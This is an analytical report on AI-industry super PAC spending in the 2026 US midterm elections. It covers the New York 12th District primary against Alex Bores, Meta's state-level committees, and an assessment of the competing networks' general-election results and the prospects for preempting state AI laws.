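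By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries. Two had not yet faced voters, and Jackson was the only one to lose, according to CNBC. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Alex Bores, in New York, had lost.

It is hard to say how many of these victories were in doubt. Sledge found that most of the primary money went to races with uncertain outcomes, but 42 percent of all the primary money went to a single race. A network could spend most of its money on one close race and still get most of its wins in easy ones.

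### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in October 2025, after Jerry Nadler decided to retire. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is one of the richest and most Democratic in the country. Leading the Future targeted him because he had pushed for a stronger RAISE Act than the governor signed, and kept opposing him after accepting the final law.

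Bores would have been one junior member of the House, and Molly White of Citation Needed argued in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that his vote would hardly have changed federal law. She thought the super PACs wanted to send a message to other candidates considering a position on AI.

Leading the Future released its first candidate ads in December 2025. Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one supported Gober without mentioning AI, and the other, which cost nearly $120,000, attacked Bores over the RAISE Act.

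In January the network turned to Bores's old job at Palantir, which works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Think Big spent $326,000 on a second ad, which said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" and had powered its deportations. This was a serious charge in a Democratic primary where most of the candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE.

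City & State (2026) reported that Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019 and became one of the leaders of its federal government business. He said he never worked on the ICE contract and had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that his campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad false and defamatory. Vlasto replied that Bores was a hypocrite and should disclose everything he had done at Palantir.

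The ad claimed more than the known facts supported. Bores had worked for Palantir while it held an ICE contract, which is different from building the technology for ICE. He said he left over Palantir's work for the agency, though City & State noted that the controversy had begun well before he departed. The network had its own tie to Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of its donors. Vlasto pointed out that Lonsdale had given to American Mission and not to Think Big, but this was a weak defense because the two groups shared leaders and most of their money.

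Bores tried to use the attacks to his advantage by presenting the race as a fight against AI billionaires. In November he had thanked the super PAC for its "partnership in raising up the issue" of AI regulation. Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, had spent less than half a million dollars on him by the end of March, and most of its support came between then and the primary on 23 June. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, set up a separate super PAC that spent another $3.3 million. Larsen said the threats to make examples of candidates had persuaded him to get involved (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

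This help made it harder for Bores to run as an underdog. Vlasto said Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress, and other candidates repeated the accusation. At a debate, Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Carson objected that Public First had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything, but he did not name them. He called the race a contest between "two philosophical movements", each with wealthy supporters.

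### Counting the money in New York

Think Big's spending grew quickly in the spring. Think Big (2026) reported spending $6.46 million against Bores by 10 June, and the final figure was more than $8.1 million. Nearly all of Leading the Future's attack money went into this race. In July, Citation Needed reported that the network had spent $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans.

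Accounts differ more on how much Public First spent. Sataua reports that it spent about $15 million supporting Bores, bringing the total for the two networks to roughly $23 million. WYSU gives a similar total for groups "linked to" OpenAI and Anthropic. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, and subtracting Think Big's share leaves about $13.2 million for Public First.

The lower figure fits the other records better. By Citation Needed's July count, Public First spent $15.6 million in total supporting Democrats, including at least $1.6 million for Foushee, which leaves at most $14 million for Bores. The higher figure may include other groups with donors from Anthropic.

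Some of the outside money came from beyond the AI industry. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Micah Lasher, a state assemblymember who had once worked for him. On primary night, Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) reported in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* that the total from all outside groups was more than $39 million. Sataua later put the total at more than $40 million, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

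Lasher won the eight-way race, with Bores second and Schlossberg third. Leading the Future had beaten its target, but Lasher had also backed AI regulation as a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. Carson had said a week earlier that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

### A warning or a backfire

Leading the Future could present Bores's loss as proof of its power, since it had promised to stop him. White had predicted that whichever side won would use its victories as "sort of a threat towards other candidates". A legislator thinking of writing an AI bill might see that Bores lost and decide to work on something else, without knowing about Bloomberg's money or Lasher's record.

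After his defeat, Bores said the AI donors had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" and had instead learned how ready people were to push back. Sledge, writing in October, suggested that the New York race had forced the industry to "step away from the limelight". Public First credited its June fundraising surge to the backlash. Anthropic's employees made their large gifts before the result was known.

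The ads' effect on the vote is less clear. Moore (2026) wrote the next day in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* that it was uncertain whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances. The ads against him made him better known in a crowded field, but so did the ads supporting him. Lasher also had Bloomberg's money and had worked for Nadler. Leading the Future does not deserve full credit for the loss, and Bores might not have finished second without the fight.

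Public First showed that it could outspend its rival to support a candidate under attack, but it could not do this often. Citation Needed put the network's spending at $20.8 million by July, and by Sledge's figures close to two thirds of that was spent supporting Bores. This was a lot to spend on a seat where Carson would have been content with the winner. The spending makes more sense as a promise of help to other legislators, but they could see that Bores had received more help than most of them could expect and had still lost.

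I think the warning probably reached politicians who were already nervous, while the backlash mattered more to donors and activists.

### Meta's campaigns in the states

Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran a separate operation that spent mainly on the people who would write state AI laws, while Leading the Future concentrated on Congress.

In August 2025, Meta launched its first committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, a name chosen to spell Meta. Built In described the committee's purpose as electing state candidates who favored AI innovation and lenient rules. Meta then launched the American Technology Excellence Project to fight strict AI regulation in other states. It also funded committees for particular states, including Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois.

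These early campaigns were small compared with those of the two networks. A Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature. Meta owns data centers in Texas, and the legislature was due to consider their water use in 2027, so the company had interests there beyond rules for AI models. Making Our Tomorrow added $66,000 across four Illinois races in early March. Meta's Texas and Illinois committees had spent a total of $1.6 million by then.

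*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) put Meta's tracked spending at $1.9 million by 22 June, compared with $26.3 million for Leading the Future. But these figures leave out most of the spending in California. Meta and Google supplied most of the money for another committee there, California Leads, which spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones, according to Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*.

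Interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Ada Briceño and promoting Mark Pulido in their Assembly race between 9 April and the primary on 2 June. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño, a labor leader, had endorsements from the state Democratic Party and Bernie Sanders, and her own polling had her well ahead of Pulido, a city councilmember. Pulido reached the November ballot and won the seat. Briceño blamed the money for getting him past the primary, which is plausible given the amount, though she was not a neutral judge.

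Larsen's spending does not fit neatly into either of the two AI camps. In New York he paid to elect a candidate who wanted stronger AI regulation. In California he helped fund the same candidate as Meta and Google, and his own committee, Grow California, spent $24 million on moderate Democrats. Airbnb, also part of the coalition, had different business concerns. A victory for this coalition was therefore not necessarily a vote for weaker AI laws.

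Technology money did much worse in California's more prominent races. KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* reported that most of the industry's preferred candidates fell short in June. Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, received less than 4 percent of the vote for governor despite more than $21 million from outside committees. Yet 11 of the 12 legislative candidates backed by two new Silicon Valley committees advanced to November, according to *the astroturf network goes statewide* by Phoenix Project, an advocacy group. Voters know less about Assembly candidates than about candidates for governor, so heavy mail and advertising can do more to shape their opinions.

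In November almost all the candidates favored by the new technology-backed committees won, and at least nine business-backed Democrats were set to join the legislature. Wolffe noted that this happened despite voters' broad distrust of AI and billionaires. Nine seats matter more in a legislature of 120 members than in a Congress of 535, especially in a state that had already passed one of the country's leading AI laws.

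## The general election and what the spending achieved (September to December 2026)

After the primaries, both networks largely stopped buying ads in congressional races. By 26 October, eight days before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although its latest reports showed $34 million in the bank. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

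### The autumn retreat

Most of Leading the Future's $7.4 million went to safe seats. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which describes Sledge's analysis, about 31 percent, or $2.3 million, went to competitive races, and only because the network was supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. The network spent a little more in the last week. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts its general-election spending at about $10 million and its remaining cash at just over $20 million.

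Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". AI companies need data centers to train and run their models, and by the autumn many voters blamed the centers for higher electricity bills. A candidate could therefore lose votes by accepting the industry's help. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the campaign. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI regulation, paid for the poll. People tend to overstate how much one fact would change their vote, so the true effect is probably smaller.

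Some of the industry's own leaders were losing faith in the spending. Stan reported on 1 October that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans for a second gift and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". Within a few days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The headline of Charles (2026), *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, went further than Altman had. He spoke a month before the election, so he was judging the primaries and the public reaction to them. Public First's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said of the rival network that "its biggest backers are walking away".

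Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. It had last explained its reserves in July, when spokesperson Jesse Hunt told Axios that the money would help it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". That describes a plan to collect friendly members of Congress, which is easier in safe seats. Safe seats, like primaries, also let a bipartisan network stay out of the fight for control of Congress. Leading the Future may have decided to spend lightly in November even before the public mood got worse, in which case the anger over data centers would have given it another reason to do so.

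Public First held back too. In July, Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, according to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. By 22 October, Citation Needed had recorded spending in 14. The network spent nothing on the general election until a few days before 26 October, when its total stood at $1.1 million. A shortage of money it could legally use on elections is a more plausible explanation than fear of voters, since the group's position was popular. Its super PACs had been nearly out of cash at the end of June, and Anthropic's gifts could not pay for campaign ads.

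### The competitive races

The table lists the main competitive races in which the two networks had supported or opposed a candidate. Several of the sums went to primary ads rather than the November election.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million or more for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D), who led 51.5% to 45.7% |
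| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Don Davis (D) won, about 50.1% to 46.8% |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |
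| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

These figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). White, who runs Citation Needed, still listed Montana as too close to call on the morning of 4 November, but Flint conceded before Sataua's article appeared later that morning.

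The AI industry made its largest bet on a competitive general election in South Carolina. AP's *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham* reports that Graham, endorsed by Trump, ran against Representative Ralph Norman in a special primary runoff for the seat of the late Lindsey Graham. Two Leading the Future committees supported her: American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC for candidates who favor data centers, which began running ads in mid-October. Andrews, her general election opponent, called her "Data Center Darline", an attack that the network's support for Graham fit.

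Published totals for the race differ. White reported nearly $4.1 million in "AI money" over the runoff and the general election, without naming the committees. Sataua reported $4.8 million and named both American Mission and Building the Future. Citation Needed later listed $5.2 million from the same two committees. Sataua's figure also comes from White's tracker, so the totals most likely grew as the tracker added late spending reports. An earlier version of Citation Needed's page listed only $1.2 million from American Mission for Darline Graham, plus $374,000 the committee had spent on Lindsey Graham. The larger figures all include runoff ads, so none of them shows what the network spent to beat Andrews.

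In North Carolina, a general election ad attacked Buckhout for having AI super PAC support, according to *The AI Election* (2026), an analysis by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. Guardrails Alliance, which by White's account had spent nothing on her primary, spent more against her in the autumn than Leading the Future had spent for her in the spring.

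Colorado was the best result for the groups that wanted more regulation. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen and focused mainly on AI regulation, helped Rutinel win the Democratic nomination. Public First then made a small but real attempt to change the result of a close race by attacking Evans, the Republican incumbent. Nearly all of that spending must have come late, because on 22 October Citation Needed showed less than $100,000 in Public First attacks on anyone except a Florida Republican.

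Public First contributed much less to Ricketts's win in Nebraska. It spent its money in his primary, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million in the general election attacking his independent opponent, Dan Osborn. In Alabama, Public First's candidate lost even though a redrawn map favored Republicans and crypto groups had spent more than $200,000 on the candidate's side.

### Opposite sides in Florida

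Florida's 25th District came closest to a direct contest between the two networks in November. Leading the Future supported Moskowitz through Think Big, and Public First supported Singer through Defending Our Values. Public First spent more than three times as much on its candidate, who lost by five points. It had also spent $740,000 against another Republican, Daniel Franzese, presumably to help Singer win the nomination, bringing its total to about $1.6 million, six times what Leading the Future spent.

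This result probably isn't an embarrassment for Public First, because the two networks don't seem to have run ads against each other all autumn. Citation Needed had already recorded the full $857,000 for Singer by 22 October, when Public First had barely begun its general-election spending. Much of the money therefore went toward getting Singer nominated, and none of it was spent in the last twelve days before the election. Moskowitz was also an incumbent Democrat in an exceptionally good year for Democrats.

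The pairing is better evidence of the networks' bipartisan approach than of the strength of their ads. The pro-safeguards network advised voters in the district to vote Republican, even those who wanted both AI safeguards and a Democratic Congress. Leading the Future helped elect a member of a party whose new majority was expected to regulate AI more strictly.

### Why a win rate misleads

A super PAC can get an impressive record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. After the election, for example, Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how certain they had looked beforehand. Fairshake won 10 of 18 competitive races, about what it could have expected by chance, and all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely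 favorite.

Fairshake's record looks worse by money spent than by number of races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing candidates, and it lost three of its four competitive general elections. One was Michigan's 4th District, still uncalled on 4 November, where it had supported the Republican Bill Huizenga. The most expensive was in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent more than $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown won, which damaged the reputation that Leading the Future had hoped to copy.

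The *Election results* page of White's tracker classes a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party, but not if they rated it likely or solid. It also reports that crypto and AI super PACs together achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. Only 72 percent of their primary money went to the winning side, because they spent more per seat, on average, where they lost.

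The AI networks' spending can be split the same way, though only roughly. Of the four candidates in the table whom Leading the Future supported, only Moskowitz won. About 96 percent of the network's money in those races went to Graham, Flint and Buckhout, who lost. Public First got the result it wanted in two of its four races, Colorado and Nebraska. Excluding the ads against Franzese, about a third of its money in the four races was spent on the winning side.

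Four races each are too few to show that one network chose better. The count is also a little unfair to both, since a primary ad succeeds if the candidate wins the nomination, as Flint, Buckhout, Marques, Ricketts and Singer all did. If only general-election ads count, Leading the Future has one clear competitive race, South Carolina, which it lost, and Public First has Colorado, which it won.

The Leading the Future network spent $37.6 million across 50 races over the cycle, including $1.1 million for Ritchie Torres in a New York district that forecasters rated solidly Democratic. Torres's victory in November adds to the network's win total but doesn't show whether its ads work. White argues that super PACs back near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their win rates. That loyalty could still be valuable, because a member from a safe seat votes on AI bills like any other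 and may stay in Congress for decades.

### A "crushing blow"

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Independent tallies partly support this. Leading the Future lost its biggest general-election race, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected members of Congress to fear the industry's PACs less. White found that crypto and AI groups were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, with $74.7 million behind the losers and $28.3 million behind the winners.

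But more than $64 million of that $74.7 million was crypto money in Ohio, so the totals reveal little about AI super PACs. White's list of losses also includes Public First's candidate in Alabama. Hashim wrote that "safety PACs won big", which fits Colorado and North Carolina but not Alabama or Florida. In the close races Sataua listed, most Republicans supported by either network lost. Public First was right that its rival did badly on election night, but its own record was mixed.

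Hunt's "deep bench" standard is more favorable to Leading the Future because it doesn't require the network to win close races. The network did help many people who will sit in the next Congress, but this is a much smaller achievement than Fairshake's after 2024. White wrote on 13 November that the crypto and AI industries' statements didn't show how badly their money had done in competitive races.

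### The swing to the Democrats

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, including a Kansas Senate seat that Democrats had last won in 1932. In such a year, a network that supports Republicans in close races will lose most of them whatever it says in its ads. Democrats won all six races in the table between a Republican and a Democrat. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which network had helped the candidate.

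Graham's defeat fits the same pattern. Republicans also lost Senate seats in Texas, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, where White lists no money from Leading the Future. Another group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, and all three lost. In Kansas, where the Republican also lost, it bought an ad that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

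The causes of the swing are a separate question from what the super PACs did. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributed the result to a rejection of Trump's agenda, the Iran war and rising costs. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credited anger over data centers for Democratic victories. Hashim thought AI had played a role but had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

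The ballot measures are the best evidence that voters cared, because people were voting directly on data centers. By Stan's count, voters opposed the centers in 40 of 41 measures. But the measures presumably reached the ballot mostly in places where opposition was already strong. They also concerned land, power and water more than the safety of AI models, so a person could vote against a nearby data center without having an opinion on whether federal law should override New York's.

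Campaigns believed the subject would help them. Tech Oversight found ads about technology companies, data centers or online safety in 136 races for Congress and governor between July and the end of October, run by 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The group wanted this result, and its count covers much more than AI because its search terms included "surveillance" and "kids online". Still, this was a large change from the spring, when both AI networks were running ads that didn't mention AI. Democrats tied data centers to the cost of living, which voters already cared about.

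Bores told Sledge that the spending in New York's primary "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It may have, but electricity bills and plans for new data centers reached far more voters than a House primary in Manhattan did. Without a comparison between Republicans backed by AI money and similar Republicans without it, there is no good way to tell whether the networks moved any of these results by a point or two. Buckhout lost by about three points and Graham by more than four, so an effect of that size would probably not have changed who won.

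### Preemption after the vote

The election changed the prospects for preemption more than either network's ads did. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) wrote that the result upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. But the new members do not take office until January 2027, and Trump can veto what they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the veto threat to push Congress toward lighter rules than many new members wanted.

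Hashim expected almost the opposite, starting from the work of two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on their draft, which a safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the FRONTIER Act. Hashim predicted that Congress would pass something stronger in early 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models, and a narrower override of state laws.

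Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members, which would leave both predictions possible. Democrats would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. A strong bill would therefore need either Trump's signature or a large Republican revolt. Hashim thought the scale of the defeat, and softer opposition from AI companies, might persuade Trump to sign.

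Outside Congress, the privacy group EPIC maintained that no president or agency can erase a state's AI law, Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025.
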